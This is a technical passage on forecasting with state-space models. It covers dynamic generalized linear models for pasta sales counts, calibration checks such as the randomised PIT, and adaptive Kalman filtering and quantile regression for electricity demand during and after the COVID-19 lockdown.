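The dynamic generalized linear model (DGLM), which West, Harrison and Migon introduced in 1985, keeps the evolution equation of a DLM and replaces the normal observation equation. For Poisson counts the new observation equation is

y_t ~ Poisson(μ_t), with log μ_t = λ_t = F_t′θ_t

The logarithm keeps the rate positive and makes effects multiply. A promotion with a coefficient of 0.56 multiplies expected sales by e^0.56, or about 1.75.

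A normal prior and a Poisson count do not combine into a normal posterior, so the Kalman update no longer applies. The DGLM gets around this by passing through the log rate:

1. Compute a_t and R_t as in any DLM. The log rate then has mean f_t = F_t′a_t and variance q_t = F_t′R_tF_t.
2. Find the gamma distribution for the rate μ_t whose logarithm has that mean and variance. If the gamma distribution has parameters s and r, with mean s/r, the conditions are ψ(s) − ln r = f_t and ψ′(s) = q_t. Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and ψ′ is its derivative. A few numerical iterations solve both equations.
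3. After observing y_t, add it to s and add 1 to r. This step is exact, because multiplying the gamma density by the Poisson probability gives another gamma density.
4. Compute the new mean and variance of the log rate, g_t = ψ(s + y_t) − ln(r + 1) and p_t = ψ′(s + y_t).
5. Pass the change back to the coefficients:

m_t = a_t + R_tF_t (g_t − f_t) / q_t

C_t = R_t − R_tF_tF_t′R_t (1 − p_t/q_t) / q_t

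The last step is called linear Bayes because it uses only means and variances and assumes the coefficients depend linearly on the log rate. If the log rate λ were known, this step would estimate the coefficients as a_t + R_tF_t(λ − f_t)/q_t. Averaging over the updated distribution of λ gives the two formulas.

Suppose a packet of pasta is on promotion today. The log of its usual sales rate has prior mean 0 and variance 0.10, and the promotion effect has mean 0.563 and variance 0.184, with no covariance between them. Today's log rate therefore has mean 0.563 and variance 0.284. A gamma distribution for the rate with s = 4 and r = 2 matches these values. The forecaster knows about as much as if the shop had sold four packets in two such days.

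The shop then sells five. The gamma parameters become 9 and 3, so the expected rate rises from 2 to 3. The mean of the log rate rises by 0.479 to 1.042, and its variance is now 0.118. The normal level rises by 0.100/0.284 of that amount, from 0 to 0.17. The promotion effect, which was less certain, rises by the rest, from 0.56 to 0.87.

### The forecast and the approximations

Before the sale, the forecast averages Poisson distributions over the possible rates:

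P(y) = ∫ (μ^y e^(−μ) / y!) × (r^s μ^(s−1) e^(−rμ) / Γ(s)) dμ

Collecting the powers of μ leaves a gamma integral, which equals Γ(s + y) / (r + 1)^(s+y). The result is the negative binomial distribution:

P(y) = [Γ(s + y) / (Γ(s) y!)] × (r / (r + 1))^s × (1 / (r + 1))^y

The forecast distribution has mean s/r and variance s/r + s/r². The first term of the variance is Poisson noise and the second is uncertainty about the rate. With s = 4 and r = 2, the mean is 2 and the variance is 3. The chance of selling nothing is 20%, compared with 14% if the rate were known to be 2. A stock manager needs figures such as the chance of selling five packets or fewer, which is 96%.

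The method makes two approximations. It assumes that the rate follows a gamma distribution, which the evolution equation does not imply, and step 5 passes only a mean and a variance back to the coefficients. If the coefficients in the example were normal, numerical integration would give the log rate a posterior mean of 1.08 and a standard deviation of 0.39. The gamma approximation gives 1.04 and 0.34, so it somewhat understates the uncertainty after this surprising observation. The difference shrinks as s grows, because the logarithm of a gamma variable is then nearly normal.

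West calls these computations highly accurate and efficient. *State-Space Modeling of Time-Varying Spillovers on Networks* (2025) uses a different approximation, which keeps a normal prior, finds the most probable coefficients by iteration and takes the variance from the curvature at that point. In the example, this gives a centre of 1.12, which is slightly too high, and a spread of 0.39, which is right.

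### Zero or not, and then how many

A plain Poisson distribution with mean 0.9 gives a 41% chance of no sale, still short of the slow seller's 52%. Berry and West therefore split each day's sales into two parts. A yes/no model gives the probability π_t that the shop sells anything. If it does, sales are 1 + x_t, where x_t is Poisson with rate μ_t. The two parts are separate DGLMs:

log(π_t / (1 − π_t)) = F_t⁰′ξ_t

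log μ_t = F_t⁺′θ_t

The yes/no part updates in the same five steps, with a beta distribution for π_t in place of the gamma. A day without sales gives no information about the amount sold on other days, so the Poisson part treats it as a missing observation.

For the slow seller, a 47.7% chance of a sale each day and a Poisson rate of 0.89 reproduce both the average daily sales and the share of days with no sales. If both numbers stayed constant, the variance would be 1.3, but the observed variance is 1.8. Price, day of the week and drift have to account for the difference.

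Each part has eight coefficients: a level, the effect of the log price, and six for the weekly pattern. The discount factors set how fast old data lose weight. They are 0.999 for the yes/no part and 0.99 for the Poisson part, equivalent to memories of about 1,000 and 100 days. Berry and West set the priors from the first three weeks of data and ran the model for a year. Then, every day for another year, they forecast the next 14 days.

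The probability of running out of stock within 14 days was estimated by simulation. The computer draws tomorrow's sales from the forecast, updates the model as if that number had occurred, draws the following day's sales, and continues for 14 days. Repeating this 5,000 times gives 5,000 possible sales paths. A high draw on Monday raises the expected sales for Tuesday, so the paths include the dependence between days. The share of paths whose total sales exceed the stock on the shelf is the estimate.

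### Why whole-number intervals cover too much

The 50% intervals for the slow seller's sales one day ahead contained about 57% of outcomes. Berry and West call this slight over-coverage, but a perfect forecaster would probably have shown it too, because their intervals add the most probable values until the total reaches the stated probability. With whole numbers, the total usually exceeds it.

The model's probability that this item would have no sales ranged from about 20% to 70%. The table shows what a 50% interval would contain if that probability were exactly right and the number sold on selling days followed the fixed Poisson rate of 0.89.

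| Probability of no sale | Values in the 50% interval | True coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1, 2 | 62% |
| 30% | 0, 1 | 59% |
| 40% | 0, 1 | 65% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 0 | 60% |
| 70% | 0 | 70% |

Coverage of 57% is therefore not evidence of a fault. The effect persists at higher sales. For a Poisson rate of 9, the four most probable values have a total probability of 49.9%, so the 50% interval needs a fifth value and covers 60%. A fairer check compares the empirical coverage with the probability that the model gives to each interval. *Deep Negative Binomial Autoregression for Sparse Spatio-Temporal Counts* (Huang, 2026) does this for weekly disease counts.

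The fast seller is a more serious case. It sold an average of 9.6 packets a day, with a variance of 30, and had no sales on only 1.6% of days. Its prediction intervals contained the actual sales less often than they should have at one, seven and 14 days ahead, even though rounding increases coverage. The model did not allow for the occasional days when sales went above 40.

### The randomised PIT

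The probability integral transform (PIT) has the same problem with whole numbers. If the forecast gives a 52% chance of no sale, every day without a sale has a PIT of 0.52 and no day has a lower value. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) notes that the ordinary PIT of a count is not uniform even for an ideal forecast.

If a shop sells y items, the randomised PIT is a uniform random number between P(y − 1) and P(y), where P(y) is the forecast probability of selling y or fewer and P(−1) is 0. In the promotion example, the forecast probability is 0.68 for selling two or fewer and 0.83 for three or fewer. If the shop sells three, the PIT is a random number between 0.68 and 0.83. If it sells none, the PIT lies between 0 and 0.20.

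These numbers are uniform between 0 and 1 when the forecast is right. Each count occurs with a probability equal to the length of its stretch, the stretches together fill the range from 0 to 1, and each number is drawn uniformly within its stretch. *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting* (Kolassa, 2016) applies the method to two sets of daily retail sales.

The random draws add noise, so a second set gives a slightly different plot. *Randomized Predictive P-values* (2017) shows that the randomisation matters most when one value has a large probability, as zero does for a slow seller. A forecaster can avoid the noise by dividing each outcome among the histogram's bars instead of drawing a random number. With ten bars, a sale of three in the promotion example adds 0.13 to the seventh bar, 0.68 to the eighth and 0.18 to the ninth. *New goodness-of-fit diagnostics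 for conditional discrete response models* (2017) finds that tests based on this version have more power.

The randomised PITs were close to uniform for the slow seller but clearly not for the fast seller, where their shape was typical of forecasts with tails that are too light.

### Calibration plots for yes/no forecasts

Uniform PITs are little evidence that the model can predict which days will have no sale, since forecasting a 52% chance every day would also give nearly uniform PITs. To test this directly with a calibration plot, the forecaster groups the days by the predicted probability of a sale and compares each group's prediction with the share of its days that had one. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points on a plot of observed share against predicted probability lie near the diagonal.

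Berry and West sorted the slow seller's predictions, which ran from 30% to 80%, into ten groups of equal width. The observed shares agreed well with the predictions, so the model separated good days from bad ones. But small errors would not show in the plot. If a year's days were spread evenly over the ten groups, each group would have about 36 days, and the 95% range for a group near 50% would extend about 16 percentage points either way.

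The fast seller's predicted probabilities of a sale ranged from 90% to 100%, and its plot showed no obvious problem. But the item had only about six days without sales in a year, too few for the plot to be likely to reveal one. The problem was in the forecasts of the amounts sold.

### A random effect for sales spikes

Counts are over-dispersed when they vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. The DGLM already adds some variance for uncertainty about the rate, but after a year of data that uncertainty is small. Berry and West add a random effect, a fresh shock ζ_t to the log rate every day:

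log μ_t = F_t′θ_t + ζ_t

The shocks have mean zero and are independent from day to day. A random-effect discount factor ρ sets their size. If q is the variance of the log rate without the shock, the shock has variance q(1 − ρ)/ρ, which brings the total to q/ρ. For the Poisson part, the forecast mean stays at about e^f, and the forecast variance becomes approximately

e^f (1 + e^f q/ρ)

Setting ρ = 1 removes the random effect, and lowering ρ to 0.2 makes the variance of the log rate five times as large. If q is 0.01, this raises the forecast variance from 9.8 to 13.1 at an expected count of 9, but only from 1.01 to 1.05 at an expected count of 1. The intervals therefore widen mostly for busy items and busy days, where the spikes occur.

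The random effect also makes the coefficients less sensitive to a single unusual day. With q = 0.01 and an expected count of 9, a day with 40 sales would raise the forecast for a similar day by nearly 30% in the plain model. With the random effect and ρ = 0.2, the forecast rises by about 16%, because linear Bayes assigns 80% of the change in the log rate to that day's shock, which doesn't carry over to the next day.

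Berry and West chose ρ = 0.2 for the fast seller by trying values on the first year of data. They did not use the test year to choose it, although results from that year had shown that the model needed a repair. In the test year, the intervals became wider, coverage moved close to nominal at all three horizons, and the PITs became much closer to uniform. The intervals also widened on ordinary days, because the model still cannot predict which days will have spikes.

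### Sharing the weekly pattern

Weekday patterns are hard to see in a slow seller's own record but clear in total spaghetti sales. Berry and West fitted a normal DLM to the logarithm of the total, simulated its day-of-week effect and used each simulated value in the models of 17 spaghetti items. Each item has a separate coefficient on the shared effect. For the four items they report, sharing the effect lowered the ranked probability score, the version of the CRPS for counts, by 3% to 11%, averaged over the 14 horizons. The comparison covers 100 days of forecasts and uses the best of four values of ρ for each model and horizon, picked after the fact.

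Both models had the same mean absolute error for the slowest-selling of the four items, which sold nothing on 91% of days, because both gave a median forecast of zero every day. Kolassa argues more generally that absolute errors are unsuitable for such data.

Shared influences also affect totals. In Huang's study, the 95% intervals for national disease totals contained the actual total in only 81% to 92% of weeks, because the forecasts treated Japan's 47 prefectures as independent given past data. For the same reason, a retailer who adds up independent item forecasts to plan deliveries for a whole category risks getting intervals that are too narrow.

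### Baskets and packets per basket

Part of the over-dispersion comes from customers who buy several packets at once. If the number of baskets is Poisson, the variance of total sales is the mean number of baskets times the average squared number of packets per basket. Suppose an average of 20 customers a day buy the item, and 68% take one packet, 22% two, 6% three and 4% four. Mean sales are then 29 packets a day and the variance is 55, nearly twice that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

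Berry, Helman and West (2018), in *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series*, model the two sources separately. The zero-or-not model with its shifted Poisson part now forecasts the number of baskets that contain the item. A second model, the binary cascade, forecasts the packets in each basket in yes/no steps: whether a basket with one packet has a second, whether one with two has a third, and so on. In the example, the chances are 32%, 31% and 40%, which multiply to give the 4% of baskets with four packets. Each step happens often enough to estimate its chance, even when the final event is rare.

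The last step of the cascade models whether a basket has more than four packets, which about 1% of baskets did. For those, the simulation draws a size from the large baskets seen in the past, so it can never produce a basket bigger than any on record. Berry and colleagues also allow the forecaster to leave the size of these baskets unspecified and report only the probability that one occurs.

The test used three spaghetti items from one store, with data from June 2015 to July 2017 and about eleven months of daily forecasts. The most popular item appeared in an average of 23 baskets a day, and its one-day-ahead 65% intervals contained about 60% of outcomes. The least popular appeared in five baskets a day, and its 65% intervals contained about 71%. The standard error over this period is about 2.6 percentage points, so both figures are roughly two standard errors from 65%. Rounding probably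 explains some of the excess for the least popular item, but it makes the shortfall for the most popular one look worse. Coverage for the third item was close to nominal, slightly above it at low levels and slightly below it at 65% and 80%.

These forecasts used no random effect, so the basket sizes alone supplied much of the interval width that the earlier model had needed a shock to produce. The study does not report the earlier model's coverage on the same items, so it is unclear how much the split improved the intervals. In point forecasts with the shared weekly pattern, the new model's mean absolute error was 1.4% to 2.6% lower than that of the earlier model applied directly to sales. Without the shared pattern, the two were about equal for two items and the new model was worse for the third.

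Two forecasts from the study show that interval coverage over a single fortnight can be misleading. The 50% intervals made on 20 March 2017 for the next 14 days contained 7, 11 and 8 of the 14 outcomes for the three items. Those made on 25 April contained 2, 4 and 5, because the forecasts were somewhat too high for the whole period. One error in the level affects all 14 days, so the 14 outcomes are closer to a single test of the intervals than to 14 separate tests.

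### The small number of items

The two studies report coverage for five items in total, all of them pasta. The two items in the first study were chosen from the 179 pasta products in one store to illustrate different kinds of demand. A supermarket chain needs forecasts for thousands of products in every store, and Berry and colleagues leave tests on very large numbers of items to future work. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) has since extended the approach from stores to individual customers.

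King and Kowal's simulations give some idea of how the basic models would do more widely. They generated 30 series with excess zeros and an upper limit of 24, and tested 50 one-step forecasts on each. Poisson and negative binomial DGLMs failed the randomised PIT test on almost every series, but both passed nearly every time on 30 simpler series of low counts. King and Kowal's own model, which rounds a hidden normal DLM to whole numbers, passed on both kinds of series when it learned the shape of the distribution from the data. They did not test Berry and West's mixture, which has a separate part for zeros, so its calibration across many items remains largely untested.

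## Electricity demand during the pandemic: adapting to a sudden change

When France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, electricity demand fell and stayed low for weeks. Power companies can store little electricity, so they schedule power stations from forecasts made a day ahead. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that the standard type of model at Électricité de France, the country's main supplier, usually had an average error of about 1%. The error rose to about 5% in the first weeks of lockdown, and staff had to correct the forecasts by hand. Obst and colleagues kept the model and used a dynamic linear model to adjust it every day.

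### An additive model with drifting weights

The first stage is a generalized additive model, which treats demand as a sum of separate effects:

y_t = β_0 + f_1(x_t1) + f_2(x_t2) + … + ε_t

Each f is a curve. One describes how demand rises as the temperature falls, and another describes how demand changes over the year. Obst and colleagues fitted the curves to French demand from 2012 to August 2019, with a separate model for each half-hour of the day.

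The curves have too many coefficients to re-estimate from a few days of lockdown. In the second stage, the forecaster therefore keeps the curves fixed and gives each one a weight. F_t contains a 1 and today's value of every curve, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data. The state θ_t contains the weights, of which the French model has only ten for each half-hour. G_t is the identity matrix, and the filter updates the weights as new demand figures arrive.

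Suppose one effect separates working days from weekends. Its standardised value is 0.63 on a working day and −1.58 at the weekend. With a level of 50 gigawatts (GW) and a weight of 4, the forecast is 52.5 GW on working days and 43.7 GW at weekends. If every day becomes like a weekend, as roughly happened in France, a level of 43.7 and a weight of 0 describe the new pattern. The filter therefore has to update only these two numbers.

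The weights cannot change the shape of a curve. Obst and colleagues also tried adjusting every coefficient of every curve with a few rounds of gradient descent, but this gave an average error of 2.78% in the first month of lockdown, no better than the best filter's 2.73%.

### The update as a gradient step

Gradient descent is the usual way to train neural networks. It moves the coefficients in the direction that reduces the error fastest, by an amount called the step size. De Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*, point out that the DLM update has the same form. The gradient of half the squared error, ½(y_t − F_t′θ)², at the prior mean a_t is −F_t e_t. Multiplying the formula for C_t from the Nile case by F_t gives

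C_t F_t = R_t F_t (1 − F_t′R_t F_t / Q_t) = R_t F_t V / Q_t

so the gain A_t = R_t F_t / Q_t equals C_t F_t / V. The update is therefore

m_t = a_t − (C_t / V) × (−F_t e_t)

The matrix C_t / V takes the place of the step size. Because it is a matrix, uncertain weights move further than well-known ones.

In the example, suppose demand on a working day is 5 GW below the forecast. If C_t / V is 0.05 for both weights, the level falls by 0.25 and the working-day weight by 0.16. This removes 7% of the error from the next working-day forecast. If C_t / V is 0.5, they fall by 2.5 and 1.6, and this removes 70%.

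The step size depends on the ratio of W to V, as the gain did for the Nile. If W is zero, the steps keep shrinking, and after eight years the filter hardly reacts to new data. A positive W keeps the steps large enough to follow a change.

### Choosing W for the French lockdown

Obst and colleagues compared several settings for W. One fixed it at zero, and another estimated it by maximum likelihood on the training data, as a diagonal matrix with each entry chosen from 31 values. Since this allows about 8 × 10¹⁴ combinations, they started from zero and repeatedly made the single-entry change that raised the likelihood most, which took fewer than 10,000 evaluations. They also tried both settings with an intervention like the one for the Nile in 1899, setting W to V times the identity matrix once, at the start of the lockdown.

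The table shows the average percentage error for three periods. Before the lockdown, the settings with an intervention give the same forecasts as those without one.

| Setting | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model, fixed | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| DLM, W zero | 1.38 | 4.81 | 2.85 |
| DLM, W estimated on past data | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
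| DLM, W zero, raised once at lockdown | – | 2.79 | 1.59 |
| DLM, W estimated, raised once at lockdown | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |

The DLM was almost useless in the first month with W at zero. Estimating W on calm years helped, but those years contained no change as fast as a lockdown. A single increase in W cut the error by more than 40% compared with the fixed model, and setting W to zero or a positive value on other days then made little difference. A regression that discounted old data exponentially, with the rate chosen on the last year of training data, had an error of 3.94% in the first month, slightly worse than the DLM with estimated W.

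The intervention improved the first forecasts only slightly, because a larger W widens the prior without moving its centre. On 16 and 17 March the root mean square error (RMSE) was 3,005 megawatts (MW) for the fixed model and 2,674 MW for the filter with estimated W and the intervention. Obst and colleagues reduced the RMSE on those two days to 1,984 MW by using data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. They measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed, scaled the changes to the size of French demand and added them to the French model. By late April this method was the worst of the adaptive methods, with an average error of 6.09%, because Italian demand recovered sooner.

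The errors in this test are smaller than a working forecaster's would be, because the models used recorded temperatures instead of weather forecasts, and because the government announced the lockdown, which made the date of the intervention easy to choose.

### Tracking the variances online

Most changes have no announced date. *Viking* (de Vilmarest and Wintenberger, 2021) doesn't need one, because it treats V and W as hidden quantities that drift over time, like the weights. The exact joint posterior of the weights and variances has no simple formula, so after each observation the algorithm approximates it with a distribution in which the weights, V and W are independent. The weights and transformed versions of the variances are given normal distributions. The algorithm fits the approximation by updating the weights and the variances in turn, normally twice per observation. The forecaster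 still has to choose how fast the variances can drift.

Viking takes smaller steps when W is uncertain. It averages the inverse of R_t over the plausible values of W and then inverts the result. If C_{t−1} is 1 and W is equally likely to be 0 or 2, R_t is either 1 or 3, and Viking uses 1.5 instead of the ordinary average of 2.

This caution can hurt performance when the model is right. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger simulated four kinds of data and compared Viking with a filter that estimates both variances from a sliding window. Viking, with a separate variance for each weight, did worse on data from a true DLM with independent inputs. It did better on the other three, including both kinds that did not come from a DLM.

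Viking's best-known test was a competition on IEEE DataPort, an engineering association's data platform, to forecast a city's hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead over 30 days from 18 January 2021. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) applied the filter to four kinds of model. For the neural network, they froze every layer except the last, whose weights the DLM adapted. The table gives the mean absolute error in MW; the city's average demand was about 1,100 MW. All the figures include a further correction based on the errors of the last 24 available hours.

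| Setting | Autoregression | Linear regression | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 14.6 | 22.8 | 22.7 | 16.7 |
| W zero | 20.5 | 15.7 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| W zero, raised once in March 2020 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 | 35.4 |
| W estimated on data before 2020 | 14.4 | 14.9 | 15.3 | 13.0 |
| W estimated, raised once in March 2020 | 16.2 | 13.6 | 14.3 | 12.3 |
| Viking | 14.4 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
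| Large constant W, set on 2020 data | 14.3 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

Keeping W at zero except for a single increase worked well in France, but here it was the worst setting for three of the four models. The test came ten months after the break. A filter that returns to W = 0 after March 2020 gives data from the lockdown spring as much weight as data from the most recent week, which probably explains the large errors.

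A large constant W slightly beat Viking for all four models. De Vilmarest and Goude note that it did not beat Viking on the data before the competition, and that the best setting depends on how the series is changing at the time. Viking came close without a value of W chosen from the pandemic year.

The winning entry combined forecasts selected from 72 candidates, including some from an early version of Viking, with weights based on recent performance. De Vilmarest and Goude also changed the mixture by hand during the month. The entry's average error was 10.84 MW, and they later calculated that it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept the original mixture. The second-placed team had an error of 11.85 MW, according to the leaderboard Farrokhabadi published in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*. A simple rule that repeated the latest day of the same type had an error of 15.5 MW.

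In *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition*, Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues (2022) found the winner's lead statistically significant, although the test lasted only thirty days. They could not statistically distinguish the teams ranked second to fifth. The competition scored only single-number forecasts, so it gives no evidence about prediction intervals.

France had a second break in the winter of 2022–23, when high energy prices and a government campaign cut demand to 10.6% below its expected level. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023) compared the same methods on that winter. The average error was 3.5% for the fixed additive model, 3.1% for the filter with W at zero, 1.9% with W estimated on past data and 1.8% with Viking. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error. Adding an index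 of how many people were at work, based on mobile phone data, lowered both to 1.7%, so the extra data helped even models that were already adapting.

### Fourteen British regions and seven US cities

The study by de Vilmarest and colleagues is the fullest test of the two-stage design, because it covers probabilistic forecasts as well as single-number ones. In Britain, they forecast the half-hourly net load of 14 regions. Net load is consumption minus the output of local wind and solar generators, and in North Scotland it is often negative. They trained the models on 2014 to 2018 and tested them on 2019 to 2021, updating them each midnight with data up to the previous midnight.

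The US forecasts cover daily electricity demand, one day ahead, in Boston, Chicago, Houston, Kansas City, Los Angeles, New York and Philadelphia in 2020 and 2021.

The normalised RMSE in the table is 1 for a forecast that always equals the average of the series. The square of the normalised RMSE is the share of the variance that the forecasts leave unexplained.

| Model | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US 2020 | US 2021 |
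|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a week earlier | 0.691 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.777 | 0.852 |
| Additive model, fixed | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.635 | 0.407 | 0.666 |
| Additive model, refitted daily | 0.338 | 0.370 | 0.377 | 0.223 | 0.214 |
| DLM, W zero | 0.337 | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.206 | 0.204 |
| DLM, W estimated on past data | 0.324 | 0.328 | 0.332 | 0.194 | 0.198 |

In Britain in 2021, the fixed model left 40% of the variance unexplained, daily refitting 14% and the DLM with estimated W 11%. Refitting and the DLM with W at zero gave nearly the same errors, which agrees with Pollock's result that updating equals refitting when the coefficients are constant. Refitting also re-estimates the curves, but that doesn't seem to have reduced the errors. A positive W helped by giving recent data more weight. The DLM also took much less computing than daily refitting, since running the filter over the whole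 data set takes less than fitting the additive model once.

Drifting weights can also make up for missing inputs. As more solar panels are installed, for example, the weight on sunshine can grow even if the model has no data on solar capacity. When de Vilmarest and colleagues removed installed wind and solar capacity from the inputs, the fixed model's error in 2019 rose by more than 10%, while the DLM's fell by 0.4%.

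### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

De Vilmarest and colleagues distrust the DLM's normal intervals because V is a single number, estimated on the training years. The size of the errors varies with the time of day and the weather, and the errors may not be normally distributed. Learning V from the errors would correct intervals that are too wide or too narrow overall, but it would not make the interval for a windy evening wider than the one for a calm night.

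They therefore forecast quantiles directly. The 90% quantile is the value that demand should stay below 90% of the time, so the 5% and 95% quantiles are the ends of a 90% interval. The pinball loss scores a forecast c of the quantile at level τ:

ρ_τ(y, c) = (1{y < c} − τ)(c − y)

For τ = 0.9, the pinball loss is 9 for a forecast that is 10 MW too low and 1 for a forecast that is 10 MW too high. Raising the forecast c by one unit increases the loss by 1 − τ when demand is below c and reduces it by τ when demand is above c. These effects balance on average when demand is below c with probability τ, so the true τ-quantile gives the lowest expected loss. The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels τ.

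Quantile regression finds the coefficients b that minimise the total pinball loss on past data. The forecast quantile is ŷ_t + b′z_t, where ŷ_t is the forecast from the first stage and z_t contains variables that may affect the spread. For Britain, z_t contained the additive model's prediction and its square, solar output, wind speed, temperature, time of day and day of the week. Each quantile level has its own coefficients, so the method does not assume a particular shape for the distribution.

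This regression can adapt too. The gradient of the pinball loss gives the online update

b_{t+1} = b_t − η (1{y_t < ŷ_t + b_t′z_t} − τ) z_t

where η is the step size. Suppose z_t is just the number 1, η is 100 MW and τ is 0.8. The quantile rises by 80 MW each time demand exceeds it and falls by 20 MW each time demand stays below. The movements cancel out if demand exceeds it one time in five, which is the right frequency for an 80% quantile. The size of a miss makes no difference, whereas the DLM moves its weights in proportion to the error. Conformal methods, which the case on drifting data streams takes up, use a similar rule.

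The quality of the forecasts depends heavily on the step size η. When de Vilmarest and colleagues applied the update to the fixed additive model in the US cities, the best single step size was 0.01 in 2020 and 0.001 in 2021. A step size of 0.1 gave a score of 1.75 in 2021, worse than forecasting the average demand every day. To avoid choosing one value, they ran step sizes from 10⁻⁸ to 1 in parallel and combined the forecasts with weights based on past pinball loss. The combination beat every single step size they report in both years.

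### When a frozen correction does harm

The next table compares the full forecast distributions. The score is the average pinball loss over the forecast quantiles, which approximates the CRPS, divided by the average distance of demand from its mean. Lower scores are better.

| Centre | Spread | Britain 2019 | Britain 2020 | Britain 2021 | US 2020 | US 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Frozen quantiles | 0.231 | 0.338 | 0.454 | 0.319 | 0.539 |
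| DLM | Normal | 0.212 | 0.217 | 0.222 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| DLM | Frozen quantiles | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.391 |
| Fixed | Adaptive quantiles | 0.204 | 0.211 | 0.216 | 0.099 | 0.097 |
| DLM | Adaptive quantiles | 0.202 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.094 | 0.094 |

Adapting both stages gave the best score in every column. In 2021 it improved on the DLM's normal distribution by 6% in Britain and 24% in the US cities. Using adaptive quantiles with the fixed model did nearly as well, because this can correct the centre of the forecast, by moving all the quantiles up or down together, as well as its width.

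De Vilmarest and colleagues expected frozen quantiles to work on top of a DLM, because the errors of a correct DLM keep the same distribution over time and a correction learned from them should stay valid. In Britain the frozen quantiles did slightly better than the normal distribution. In the US cities they more than tripled the CRPS in 2021, from 0.123 to 0.391 (lower is better). A grid operator there would have done better to use the DLM's mean alone, since the CRPS of a single number is its absolute error, and the mean's normalised absolute error was 0.166 that year.

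De Vilmarest and colleagues suggest that the pandemic changed daily life more in big cities, and they also found that adapting helped more in London than elsewhere in Britain. Extrapolation may have contributed. The variables in the US correction included the additive model's prediction, its square and its long-term trend. When these moved outside the range of the training years, a frozen linear formula would have kept applying the old coefficients to them, which could bring the fixed model's error back into a forecast whose centre the DLM had already corrected.

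The data from before 2020 would not have revealed the problem. A forecaster who adds a correction to an adaptive model should therefore adapt the correction too, or at least keep scoring the uncorrected forecast alongside the corrected one.

### What the reliability checks leave untested

De Vilmarest and colleagues checked calibration with reliability diagrams, which plot the share of outcomes below each forecast quantile against the quantile's level. For Britain in 2019 and 2021, the fixed model's curve was clearly off the diagonal, probably because its forecasts were biased. The curve for the DLM's normal quantiles was much closer to the diagonal, and the curve for the adaptive quantiles was closer still.

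Errors can cancel out in a diagram for a whole year, so they also tracked over time how often midday demand fell below the forecast 80% quantile. For the fixed model, this frequency left the 95% band expected by chance, while for the adaptive model it was much steadier. The band assumes independent errors, but errors on neighbouring days are rarely independent, so even a good model's frequency would sometimes fall outside it.

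This rolling check covers only one quantile level and one time of day. An 80% quantile that is well calibrated at midday could still be poorly calibrated on winter evenings, when demand is highest and a shortage is most likely.

The larger gap is in the tails. British reserves should be sufficient in all but four hours a year, which requires forecasting the 99.95% quantile. The highest quantile in the British regression was 97.5%, which demand is expected to exceed for about 219 hours a year. The earlier model that the study extends had a separate distribution for the extremes, but the adaptive version left it out. The CRPS is also a weak check on the extremes, because the pinball loss shrinks to zero as the quantile level approaches 0 or 1.

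Applying the online update at 99.95% would be difficult. After one miss, the quantile needs 1,999 half-hours (about six weeks) without another miss to return to its previous level. A correct 99.95% quantile would fail in only about 12 hours of the three test years, and those hours would probably be bunched into a few spells of unusual weather. National reserves also depend on how the regions' errors coincide, but the study forecast each region separately. *Adaptive Calibration of Day-Ahead Flexibility Reserve Requirements Under Distribution Shift* (2026) recalibrates reserve levels directly, using Texas grid data for 2024 and 2025, where the tails of the errors changed with the season and the year.

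### French forecasts in 2026

De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, filtered the weights of a fitted model of French national demand, using Viking to track W and keeping V constant. They then let V depend on temperature, cloud cover, holidays and the time of year, but kept the forecast distribution normal. Both versions looked calibrated on a reliability diagram, and the CRPS improved only from 285 to 281 MW. But the pinball loss fell by 14% at the 1% quantile and by 11% at the 99% quantile, so the improvement was mostly in the tails, which have little weight in the CRPS.

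Combining three weather forecasts improved the results further. Demand was harder to predict when the three led to different demand forecasts, so the researchers added the size of the disagreement to the variance model. The resulting model's loss was 21% lower at the 1% quantile and 17% lower at the 99% quantile than that of Viking with one weather forecast. The variance model's coefficients are frozen, as the quantile correction in the US cities was, and the tests on 2023 and 2024 included no new shock like the lockdown. The researchers suggest adaptive coefficients as future work.

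In *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026) replaced the additive model's curves with signatures, numerical summaries of the recent path of demand and temperature. A ridge regression turns these into a few effects, and a Kalman filter adapts one weight for each effect, with W estimated on the training years. They ran the model with several window lengths and averaged the results using weights that depend on past performance.

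On French demand two days ahead, from January 2024 to June 2026, the RMSE was:

| Model | RMSE (MW) |
|---|---|
| Additive model, fixed | 1,504 |
| Additive model with drifting weights | 1,280 |
| Signatures with drifting weights | 1,168 |
| TiDE, a neural network trained on the same data | 1,205 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained model used without further training | 1,774 |

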